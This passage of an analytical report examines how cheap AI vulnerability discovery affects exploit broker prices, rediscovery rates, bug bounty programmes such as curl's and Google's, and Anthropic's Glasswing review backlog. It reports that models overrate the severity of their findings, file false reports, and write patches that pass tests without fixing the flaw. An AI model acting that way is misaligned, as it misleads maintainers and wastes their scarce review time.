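Xint also dates the failed attempt to "eight months ago", which does not match the May date, so the length of the series is uncertain. The cost fell by a factor of ten from July to September, which would mean it halved about every 18 days. If each figure comes from a single run, luck could account for much of the drop.

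The choice of flaw matters more. Xint sells searches like these, and it chose a flaw that it knew existed. A real searcher doesn't know whether the code has a serious flaw, and has to pay for searches that find none. RAND's re-test, which cost less than $20, had the same advantage because every challenge had a solution. The series also could show a dramatic fall only with a flaw that models missed in May and found by September. If models could already find a flaw cheaply in May, the cost of finding it would have changed little, and if they still missed it in September, there would be no cost to report.

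The $4.24 also covers only finding a flaw, not exploiting it or checking that the report is right. Xint acknowledges the missing check in a webinar, *What Does a Bug Actually Cost?*, which proposes counting the human effort needed to validate, prioritise and fix what a model finds.

On SCONE-bench, the cost fell more slowly, and this estimate is probably more reliable because it covers several flaws. Over four generations of Claude models, the median amount of text a model processed per successful exploit fell by 70%. An attacker could therefore get about 3.4 times as many successful exploits for the same computing budget as six months earlier, so the cost per exploit halved about every three and a half months. But this figure also counts only successful runs. The cost of a whole search could fall faster if newer models fail less often, or more slowly if the remaining flaws are harder to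 find.

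## How model-found flaws affect the broker market

A broker's customer wants an exploit that will keep working and that nobody else has. Cheap AI searches for flaws threaten both. If another attacker finds the same flaw, the exploit is no longer exclusive, and if the software's maker finds it, a patch will probably follow. More searching could make exploits less valuable even if they stayed as hard to build. It could also leave fewer exploits that are exclusive and unpatched, which would make those more valuable.

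### What a buyer loses when others find the flaw

Suppose a spy agency thinks access to a certain kind of phone is worth $1 million a year. If the chance of someone exposing the flaw stays the same from year to year, then, ignoring upkeep,

value of the exploit = value per year × expected lifetime

An exploit with an expected lifetime of seven years is worth $7 million to this agency, and one with an expected lifetime of one year is worth $1 million. To an agency that needs an exploit only for a three-month operation, the one-year exploit is worth only about a fifth less than the seven-year one, because it has about a 78% chance of lasting three months, compared with about 96%.

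Losing exclusive access to an exploit can hurt a buyer even while the exploit still works, because another attacker may use it carelessly and alert defenders. Ellis argues that a detected exploit is worse than worthless, since detection can reveal who used it and help defenders recognise similar tools.

### How often people found the same flaw before AI

Two studies from 2017 tried to measure rediscovery. RAND obtained records of 207 exploits from a private group that supplied governments and searched public sources for signs that outsiders had found the same flaws. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris counted how often two separate parties reported the same flaw to a software maker.

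| | RAND | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 207 exploits, 2002–2016 | More than 2,600 flaws, mostly of high or critical severity |
| What counts as rediscovery | An outsider publicly discloses a flaw the group holds | A second party reports the flaw |
| When counting stops | March 2016 | When the flaw becomes public |
| Main result | 5.76% of the group's stock in a median year | 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox, 21.9% for Android |
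| Over 90 days | 0.87% | About 9.5% for Chrome, 20% for Android |

The rates differ partly because the studies cover different flaws. The private group kept flaws that were useful for spying, and some of its researchers had worked for governments. Herr and colleagues' sample includes many flaws that automated tools can find, and two people running similar tools are likely to find the same ones.

The 5.76% figure also understates the risk to a new exploit, because it covers the group's whole stock, including old exploits that had already survived for years. RAND's survival table follows each exploit from its discovery. Of the 127 exploits with complete dates, outsiders found 26 within a year, or about 20%, which is close to the Android figure. That rate may be slightly high, since outsiders eventually found half of those 127 exploits but only 40% of the full set.

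RAND estimated that exploits last 6.9 years on average, with a 95% interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. But those the group had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average, which is probably closer to what a broker's customer gets. RAND found no type of flaw or software for which exploits reliably lasted longer.

Neither study measured how often two secret buyers hold the same exploit, because neither had a second buyer's records. Both studies also predate AI searches for software flaws. Ellis thinks RAND's estimates of exploit lifetimes are almost certainly too long for 2026.

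### The half-day

Even before AI, heavy searching could make a class of flaws less useful to exploit developers. After researchers learned that attackers had exploited flaws in how software handles fonts, so many began looking for similar ones that they nearly eliminated the class. RAND reports that some researchers thought the remaining font flaws weren't worth exploiting because someone else would soon find them.

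Claudia d'Antoine, who runs the security company Margin Research, thinks AI has turned zero-days in much of the most popular software into "half-days" (*Introducing the Half-Day*, 2026). A half-day is a zero-day in software that leading AI models search so heavily that buyers must expect the flaw to be short-lived, though it still has some value because the exploit works. AI companies have hired many of the best exploit researchers, and the most widely used software is an obvious place to train their models.

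Buyers already take a risk because they generally cannot inspect an exploit before paying for it. With a half-day, they also risk finding that a rival has the same one or that they already own several like it. The tool that found the flaw may belong to an outside company, which makes secrecy harder to guarantee. d'Antoine expects the half-day market to swing quickly between oversupply and shortage, depending on the software, the type of exploit and which open models lead at the time.

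Such a swing could happen if a new model let many researchers build exploits for the same browser within a few weeks, giving buyers more than they needed. The browser's maker could then use the same model to find and patch most of the flaws, and every buyer would need a replacement at once. RAND suggested in 2017 that a few spare exploits might be enough, given how long exploits lasted, but spares provide much less protection if one new model can expose them all in the same month.

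The half-day is a plausible prediction, but nobody has measured it the way RAND measured older exploits. D'Antoine points to the steep rise in published CVEs, which shows that people are finding more flaws but doesn't show how long secret exploits survive.

### Whether AI searches find the same flaws

In January 2026, AISLE reported a flaw in OpenSSL, the encryption software that much of the internet relies on. An Anthropic researcher independently reported the same flaw 63 days later, before a fix was out. Fort, who works at AISLE, believes this was the first zero-day that both companies had found, and presents it in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* as evidence that AISLE's system can beat a stronger model. For a broker, it matters more that two companies found the same secret so close together. However, few buyers would have wanted this flaw, because OpenSSL rated it low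 severity and its main effect is a crash.

AISLE found five of the seven flaws that OpenSSL fixed in April, and other groups independently reported three of those five. In the previous release, someone else had also found only one of AISLE's twelve flaws, according to *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* (2026). If the true rate of duplicate finds had stayed the same, chance would produce a rise this large about one time in 20.

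Some of that rise may come from differences in severity. All of AISLE's April flaws were low severity, while the January set included a serious one, and minor flaws tend to have more finders. Herr and colleagues cite Bugcrowd figures showing rediscovery rates of 16.9% for the most serious flaws and 28.1% for the next level down. They found second reports for only 2 of 57 OpenSSL flaws, but the project's records were incomplete. For example, two groups discovered Heartbleed within days of each other in 2014, and OpenSSL credited only one.

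Linux developers have also seen different people use AI to find the same bugs. In May 2026, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, told contributors that if they had found a bug with AI, someone else had probably found it too (Security Boulevard's *Torvalds Offers Guidance as AI Bug Reports Clog Up Linux Security Workflow* (2026)). Lang writes in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) that Red Hat was receiving reports of the same flaw from several independent groups using language models. The duplicates arrived during the embargo, the period when people who know about a flaw keep it secret while developers prepare a fix.

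Linux's documentation now requires people to report AI-found bugs publicly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*. The flaw behind a secret Linux exploit can therefore become public as soon as one other person finds it with AI and follows the rules, even if no patch exists yet.

These accounts show that duplicates are common but don't give a rate. Developers notice when two people report the same flaw, but they can't count flaws that one person found and kept secret. A 2025 case is closer to what worries exploit buyers. Google's BigSleep found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that Google separately believed attackers were preparing to use. Ellis describes it as the first public case of an AI agent making an exploit useless before it was first used.

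One AI search can also miss flaws that another finds. In May 2026, Mythos found one real flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and curl's developers fixed it. AISLE then searched the fixed version and found six more, according to Fort. The two searches used different models and procedures. Torvalds's warning probably applies best to people who run a popular model in the obvious way.

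### The case for a price collapse

People who argue that cheap discovery will make exploit prices collapse usually assume that finding flaws is the main cost, that models can attack the hardest targets, and that demand will not grow enough to absorb the extra supply.

Old figures suggest that finding the flaw may not account for most of an exploit's price. In 2017, RAND estimated that a flaw took about a month to find and 22 days to turn into an exploit. Labour cost about $30,000, excluding failed attempts, and about $17,000 of that went on finding the flaw. Governments paid $50,000 to $100,000 for most exploits, so eliminating the cost of finding flaws would have saved only a sixth to a third of the price.

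The price could still fall by far more than $17,000 if cheap discovery allows many more teams to supply the same kind of exploit. RAND concluded that most of an exploit's price came from scarcity, not labour, and the added supply could remove that scarcity premium. AI can also reduce the other costs, as XBOW's six-day Chrome chain showed.

It is less clear that models can attack the hardest targets. XBOW's chain and the one GPT-6 Astra built in OpenAI's tests show that AI can help break into well-defended browsers. Neither was a zero-click attack on a phone, the most expensive item on brokers' lists. Phones are also becoming harder to attack. In September 2025, Apple introduced hardware protection against memory errors, and its own tests against three years of spyware exploits suggested that it would block most workable attacks. Apple has an interest in that conclusion, and Ellis notes that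 researchers have already got around a related protection on Google's Pixel phones.

Growing demand will not necessarily keep prices up. If many teams can make an exploit cheaply, competition pushes its price towards the cost of production even when extra buyers increase sales. Demand affects price more when only a few teams can supply the exploit, as with phone chains. There is some evidence that demand is growing. Ellis cites Google's count of 90 zero-days used in attacks in 2025, up from 75 in 2024, with spyware companies responsible for more of them than state hacking groups for the first time. But models could also reduce demand for brokers' products if, as d'Antoine suggests, some customers come to believe they can produce all the exploits they need themselves.

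A collapse is therefore most likely for software that is easy to search for flaws and that many teams can attack. WordPress, the target of Kues's exploit, fits that description much better than the software targeted by an iPhone exploit chain.

### The case for more expensive chains

The opposite prediction is that AI will make long-lasting chains scarcer and more expensive. A chain stops working when its maker fixes any necessary part, so it has a shorter life than its components. If each component has RAND's average lifetime of 6.9 years and the components fail independently, then

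expected lifetime of a chain = 6.9 years ÷ number of components

A chain of five flaws would last about 1.4 years, and a chain of ten about eight months. If AI searches doubled the rate at which others found each flaw, the ten-flaw chain would last four months. A buyer who wanted continuous access would then need about three chains a year instead of one or two.

Ellis argues that this has already begun. Top prices for phone chains roughly tripled from the early 2020s because the cost of assembling and maintaining a chain rose faster than AI reduced the cost of finding flaws. But those prices date from 2023 to 2025, before models could build a browser chain. Models that can help with assembly and repair might reverse the trend. GPT-6 Astra has already adapted its own browser chain to a version with more defences.

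A scarcer exploit chain also doesn't have to sell for more. Herr and colleagues recognised in 2017 that rediscovery shortens the time for which a flaw is valuable, but may raise its value during that time by making such flaws scarce. If a month of access becomes twice as valuable and the chain lasts half as long, its price stays the same.

Prices are most likely to rise for exploits for flaws that models keep missing, since these exploits would be scarce but not short-lived. But a buyer can't be sure that models will keep missing a flaw, because the next model may easily find one that every current model misses.

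### What prices in 2026 show

Crowdfense's highest prices for iPhone and Android chains were the same in April 2026 as in 2024. This is only weak evidence against an early collapse or an early surge, because a list price is a maximum, the strongest models came out after April, and the effects of scarcer chains and shorter lifetimes on price could have offset each other. The anonymous WordPress seller's asking price from May is even weaker evidence, because there is no earlier price from the same seller to compare it with.

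These 2026 prices do not show which of the two predictions is right. Finding out would require the prices actually paid for the same kind of exploit before and after the models improved, and how long each exploit lasted.

Both predictions could also be right about different products. Before 2024, Zerodium cut its price for one-click iPhone chains from $1.5 million to $1 million because too many researchers were offering them, according to Ellis. But top prices for zero-click chains kept rising. If AI has a similar effect, the price gap between ordinary exploits and the best ones will widen, and an average price might barely change.

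### Whether models will run out of flaws

Models can find each flaw only once, but programmers keep adding new ones. If the number of new flaws and the share found and fixed both stay constant, the stock settles at

remaining flaws = new flaws per year ÷ share found and fixed per year

If a program gains 100 flaws a year and developers fix 10% of its existing flaws each year, the total will settle at 1,000. If AI raises the share fixed each year to 50%, the total falls to 200. If programmers also start adding 200 flaws a year, perhaps because AI helps them write more code, it settles at 400. The program never runs out of flaws in this example, but it has fewer of them, which makes exploits harder to replace. The average flaw also survives for two years instead of ten, so exploits stop working sooner.

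WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* argues that discoveries of software flaws could eventually peak and decline. Old software contains a finite number of flaws, and AI might find most of them. Developers could also use the same models to check new code before release. Its author, Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET, admits that this optimism may be misplaced.

The number of fixes has grown, with Microsoft's monthly updates covering 118 CVEs in May 2026 and 622 in July. But this count measures how quickly people are removing flaws, not how many are left. A falling count can also mislead. In a dissertation written before AI models could find such flaws, Ozment found evidence that the rate of discovery in OpenBSD was decreasing. Mythos Preview later found a 27-year-old flaw there, so some of the apparent improvement in security may have come from the limits of older search methods.

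Work at Arizona State University shows how much the number of flaws found depends on the search method. According to WeLiveSecurity, a team led by Yan Shoshitaishvili wanted to match the 479 flaws that Mythos had reportedly found in the Linux kernel. The team found about 300 with older GPT models, about 600 with better procedures, and about 1,000 after training the models on the properties of known flaws, so each improvement uncovered flaws that earlier searches had missed.

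The overlap between two searches can give a rough estimate of the total:

estimated total = flaws in search A × flaws in search B ÷ flaws in both

If 400 of Mythos's 479 flaws were also among the team's 1,000, the kernel would have had about 1,200 findable flaws, and the two searches would have found most of them. If only 50 were in both, the total would be about 9,600. WeLiveSecurity does not give the overlap. The formula assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, so it usually underestimates the total.

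Finding flaws doesn't reduce the stock of usable flaws unless someone fixes them. Shoshitaishvili's team found flaws faster than it could investigate and report them. Until a flaw is fixed, a broker's customer may have lost exclusivity but still have a working exploit. Some products no longer receive updates, so flaws in them, which RAND calls "immortal", can remain useful indefinitely.

Rewriting software may reduce the stock of flaws more permanently than finding them one at a time. Google has been writing more of Android's code in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. Ellis reports that Android's memory-safety flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. This reduces a common source of the flaws used in exploit chains, although Rust does not prevent logic errors.

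### Who can search, and when

The effect on brokers also depends on who has the best models. Developers of closed models can refuse requests, monitor use and give software makers early access. They can't do this with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. Private use matters to people building secret exploits because no outside company sees what they are looking for.

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks. If that gap holds, an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI described in September, would arrive around March or April 2027. Software makers could use the time to find and fix many of the flaws that such a model could discover. Defenders and customers with access to the closed model might search first for the flaws that exploits rely on, and anyone with enough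 computing power could do the same months later.

The gap between models may overstate how long defenders have, because a skilled team can get much more from an older model, as the Arizona State researchers did when they passed Mythos's count. Governments and large contractors may also have access to closed models that the public lacks. Finding flaws early helps only where the fixes arrive in time. Six months may be enough to remove most of what the next open model could find in software that makers update quickly, such as browsers, but the flaws would still be there in a router that nobody updates.

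## How model-found flaws affect bounty programmes

Bug bounties pay people for the time they spend looking for flaws. Models have made the search much cheaper, but someone still has to check each report and fix the real flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the data-transfer program curl, described this imbalance in an October 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026). He quoted an example from the company Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, or about 9 cents per finding. If an engineer spent 30 minutes on each, checking them all would cost $128,000, or about $36 per finding.

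Contrast Security sells security tools, and the figure of 30 minutes per report is an assumption. That would be too low for curl, where Stenberg estimates that each report takes hours to days of work, and better reports take longer.

What a report costs a programme depends on what is in it.

| Report | What the programme has to do | What it gains |
|---|---|---|
| False | Show that the claimed flaw does not exist | Nothing |
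| Duplicate | Check the report and match it to an earlier one | A hint that others can find the flaw too |
| Real bug with no effect on security | Check it, argue about its severity, fix it eventually | Slightly better software |
| Valid vulnerability | Check it, fix it, publish a warning, pay the reward | Safer software |

Programmes normally pay only for valid vulnerabilities, so cutting rewards saves money only on those. Staff still spend as much time on the other reports, unless lower rewards also lead people to stop sending them.

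### Curl ends its bounty

Curl's bounty began in April 2019 and was manageable for years. By September 2025, the programme had received almost 600 reports. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes a team of seven experienced developers who were receiving three or four reports a week that month. Someone usually replied within an hour, and assessing the report took anywhere from hours to several days.

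curl ended its bounty on 31 January 2026, after confirming 87 flaws and paying more than $100,000. It confirmed about one flaw for every seven reports and paid roughly $1,150 per flaw, close to the average payment on HackerOne's platform. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), a post on Stenberg's blog, calls the decision "an attempt to reduce the terror reporting".

The problem at that point was false reports. Stenberg's talk includes one that described a nonexistent function and a crash that never happened. A bounty makes such reports worth sending. If a report costs 50 cents to generate and has a 1% chance of earning $1,000, its sender makes $9.50 on average, even though 99 out of 100 reports waste the developers' time.

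False reports then almost disappeared. Stenberg dates the change to spring 2026 and says that reports are now typically accurate, though far too long (*ignore the slop*, 2026). Ending the bounty may have helped, but models also improved over the same months, so curl's experience doesn't show how much each contributed.

The number of reports still went up, even though curl no longer paid for them. Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* of 24 October 2026 reports about ten new ones a day over a weekend and the days that followed. That was about 20 times the rate of a year earlier, though the week was unusually bad. AI had played some part in all the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months. HackerOne had found earlier that reports tend to fall when a programme cuts its rewards. That may not hold once a search costs almost nothing, because people who report flaws for credit or to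 try out a tool don't need a bounty.

Valid reports are now the main strain on the curl team. Curl published 24 vulnerabilities with its October release, according to the 16 October issue of *Daniel's week* (Stenberg, 2026), and the team also had to prepare 55 patches for three older versions. By 24 October it had another 13 confirmed flaws to deal with. Stenberg says the team can usually fix a flaw quickly after confirming it, so the scarce resource for curl is the time of people who can judge reports.

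curl left HackerOne when its bounty ended but later returned, and under its current disclosure policy it accepts private reports there without offering a reward. Since 26 October, it has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help to assess and fix them. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that over 90% of recent submissions fell below high severity. Public reporting lets attackers read about a flaw before users have the fix, but Stenberg accepts that risk for minor flaws because key developers were at the limit of what they could handle.

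Curl can't just ignore minor flaws, because if it refused to issue a CVE entry for a real vulnerability, the reporter could appeal and another organisation would issue one. The project can stop paying bounties, but it has much less control over the work of handling reports.

### Lower rewards at the Internet Bug Bounty

HackerOne runs the Internet Bug Bounty, which uses money from software companies to reward people who find flaws in open-source programs. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports that the programme had awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012, with 80% going to discoveries and 20% to fixes. The programme then stopped taking new submissions. HackerOne said AI-assisted research was uncovering flaws faster and more widely, which had changed the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them.

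The pause also affected projects that had not chosen it. Node.js, which developers use to run JavaScript outside a browser, had relied on the fund since 2016. Its *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explains that the project suspended its own bounty for lack of money.

In May 2026, HackerOne cut the programme's rewards. The last column shows how many reports at the new rate would cost as much as one at the old rate.

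| Severity | Old reward | New reward | Cut | New reports for the price of one old report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | $9,250 | $2,257 | 76% | 4.1 |
| High | $4,429 | $1,009 | 77% | 4.4 |
| Medium | $1,843 | $297 | 84% | 6.2 |
| Low | $597 | $68 | 89% | 8.8 |

A critical flaw now earns about 33 times as much as a low-severity one, up from about 15 times. This change is consistent with AI having increased the supply of minor flaws the most, and Stenberg also finds that newly discovered flaws tend to be less serious. At $100 an hour, spending an hour checking a low-severity report would now cost more than the reward.

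The bounty cuts between April and May are too large and too sudden to reflect a change in how much harm the flaws could do. But the table does not show that the programme received nine times as many low-severity reports, since its sponsors may have given less money or HackerOne may have wanted to save more of it for fixes.

### Google pays less for common flaws and more for rare ones

Google changed its Chrome and Android bounties at about the same time. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) describes a surge of reports produced with AI tools, many of which were poor or described flaws that attackers could not use in practice. Google reduced many of its Chrome rewards. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports that Google shifted Android rewards towards the flaws that most affect users and categories that are harder for AI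 tools to detect.

The highest Android reward rose to $1.5 million. According to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M*, this is for a zero-click chain that takes over the security chip in a Pixel phone and persists there. A chain that does not persist earns up to $750,000. For Chrome, TechRadar reports a maximum of $250,000 for a full chain, plus possible bonuses. XBOW's AI-built chain earned $250,000, so researchers who use AI can already reach the top of the Chrome scale.

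A bounty programme can lower its rewards and still spend more overall. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* quotes Google as expecting its total payments to rise in 2026, even if a single report earns less. Google paid researchers $17.1 million in 2025, according to TechRadar. If the average payment halved, Google would have to pay for more than twice as many reports to exceed that total.

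### Anthropic's backlog

Anthropic's search of open-source software shows how far finding flaws can get ahead of the rest of the work. Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April 2026, gives selected companies and open-source projects access to Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also runs its own searches and reports the results to maintainers, the people who look after open-source projects. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) gives these totals for 2 November.

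| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates the models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Some of the reported findings are not among the confirmed ones. Only 1,862 went through the outside firms. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly to maintainers, and those may include false alarms. The dashboard also leaves out flaws that Glasswing partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products.

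The queue of candidate flaws awaiting review is growing. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that people reviewed about 6,000 findings in six months, or roughly 1,000 a month. But the number of candidates rose by 11,813 between 8 September and 2 November, or more than 6,000 a month. At those rates, models produce about six candidates for each one people review. Anthropic says it is still "bottlenecked on our human capacity" and has held back many confirmed bugs because it could not process the reports.

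VulnCheck, which maintains one of the lists of exploited flaws, has been the project's most persistent critic. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity objects to the slow pace of fixes, the number of duplicates and the claim that 94.2% of reviewed findings are real. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and promotes its products alongside the analysis, but Garrity uses publicly available numbers.

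Garrity counts 217 fixes, compared with 629 on Anthropic's dashboard. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) attributes the difference to two ways of counting. The 217 are individual findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. The 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, even if they never answered the report. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gave the equivalent figures as 202 and 421, so the ledger gained 15 fixes in two months while the dashboard gained 208.

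The larger figure is probably closer to the number of flaws fixed, but it is only 12% of the number reported. Many of the reports are recent, since the ledger grew from 2,736 entries to 7,349 over those two months, and more of the flaws will be fixed later. KIberblick, which runs its own small AI search service, says that maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported. It attributes this to the checks it makes before sending a report, but the maintainers may also have been less busy, since only 15 projects were involved.

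Duplicates are weaker evidence than they appear for Garrity's argument that other people find and fix flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. Garrity found two duplicates in September and about 1,670 in November, but *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in Anthropic's ledger as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. Rediscoveries by outsiders fall into other categories. Garrity's September analysis includes better evidence of outside rediscovery, as maintainers had patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them.

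The repeats still caused extra work. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals, including the number of reports sent to maintainers, because many of those reports described a bug that another of its reports already covered. In October, Anthropic had said it had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). The November total of 3,225 is probably lower because of this correction.

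Garrity also asks how the share of true positives could rise while duplicates and withdrawn findings accumulated. This is possible because Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive if the bug is real, even if someone else had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely ever to fix it. The 94.2% rate also covers only the findings that outside firms reviewed, about 17% of the total. Anthropic calls the rate only one proxy for impact and considers the number of patches more reliable, though slower to show progress.

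### Forty-five reports to curl

Curl's experience shows how much that definition matters. In October 2026, a curl maintainer enrolled the project in Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service that sends projects the models' reports without human review. Anthropic says the service is meant for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws (*OSS Scanner*, 2026). On 5 November, curl received 45 reported vulnerabilities in a single email, plus 23 ordinary bugs. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the team's verdicts on the 45.

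| Verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

These results replace the interim count that VulnCheck quoted, in which curl had rejected 19 of 34 reports. The models were right 91% of the time if any real bug counts as a true positive, which is close to Anthropic's overall rate, but 11% of the time if only vulnerabilities count. The change recommended in the "completely wrong" report would have created the flaw that the report described.

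The 11% and the 94.2% could both be accurate. Anthropic's models had rated 44 of the 45 flaws as low severity, whereas Anthropic prioritises critical and high-severity findings when it sends work to the outside firms. Curl had also recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Even so, the proportion of ordinary bugs was nearly twice the roughly 43% curl had seen in vulnerability reports earlier in the year. Stenberg considers the reports high-quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities.

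Models can also overrate the severity of the flaws they find. Of the ledger entries that both Claude and a maintainer had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. A bounty benchmark that let the model rate its own findings would considerably overstate their value.

VulnCheck also reports that attackers have used only two of the 442 CVEs it credits to Anthropic. Most of the flaws may be of little use to attackers, but the number could also be low because Anthropic reports flaws so that maintainers can fix them before an attack. The flaws are recent too, so attackers may still use more of them.

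### Paying for fixes, or for people

If flaws are cheap to find but expensive to fix, the obvious response is to move money towards fixes. HackerOne suggests this in its statement about the pause, but it would help only if people submit good patches.

Models also write patches, but unreliably. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet), security researchers at 1Password asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious and complicated flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw and introduced no errors into the program's behaviour. Few patches met this standard. Some closed one way of exploiting the flaw but left others open, and some passed the tests without fixing the underlying mistake.

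BountyBench's patch scores were much higher, but it tests each patch against only one known exploit. Mierczuk and colleagues describe patches that could pass such a check and still leave the software vulnerable. They deliberately chose hard cases and used models from before GPT-6 Astra, so their results may understate how well models can patch ordinary flaws in late 2026.

A few of the patches that came with Anthropic's reports to curl were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through the report and write the fix. On 18 November, 11 of the bugs were still open. Stenberg has also seen a steep rise in proposed code changes written partly with AI, and curl now allows each contributor only two open proposals at a time. A bounty for patches could therefore attract many plausible patches that maintainers have to check, much as bounties for flaws attracted plausible reports.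 Paying maintainers for their time would address the shortage of it more directly, but the money would buy reviews rather than a countable number of flaws.

HackerOne says programmes will continue to need human researchers. The business logic errors in its 2025 survey provide some support, because a person who knows how a business works has an advantage in finding them. Google's new rewards are based on a similar assumption. But the survey predates the 2026 models, and the set of flaws that only people can find may keep shrinking.

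Stenberg expects reports to keep increasing as the tools improve, but eventually to slow down because the models are mostly finding old bugs. Meanwhile, the number of maintainers is not growing nearly as fast as the number of reports. He names more than two dozen other projects under the same pressure, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel.

### Dollar scores before and after the cuts

Since the 2026 cuts, the size of a bounty has depended partly on how many people can find the same kind of flaw with AI. This complicates benchmarks that score models in dollars, because the models being tested affect the size of bounties.

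If one model finds a single critical flaw and another finds 20 low-severity ones, the first scores $9,250 and the second $11,940 at the Internet Bug Bounty's old rates. At the new rates, they score $2,257 and $1,360, so the change in rates reverses their ranking even though neither model's findings have changed.

Comparisons over time would be worse. A model that finds two high-severity flaws, five medium ones and 20 low ones would score $30,013 at the old rates and $4,863 at the new ones. If a later model found three times as many flaws of each kind and the tester used the new rates, it would score $14,589, less than half the earlier model's score at the old rates.

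A test can keep its dollar scores comparable by using one price list for every model. BountyBench uses awards from 2025 or earlier, so its totals remain comparable as long as nobody updates the awards, but those awards no longer indicate what a programme would pay. DeepBinary values new flaws in Windows at Microsoft's maximum published rewards. If Microsoft follows Google in cutting rewards for flaws that models find easily, a model tested after the cut could find more flaws than its predecessor but receive a lower dollar score.
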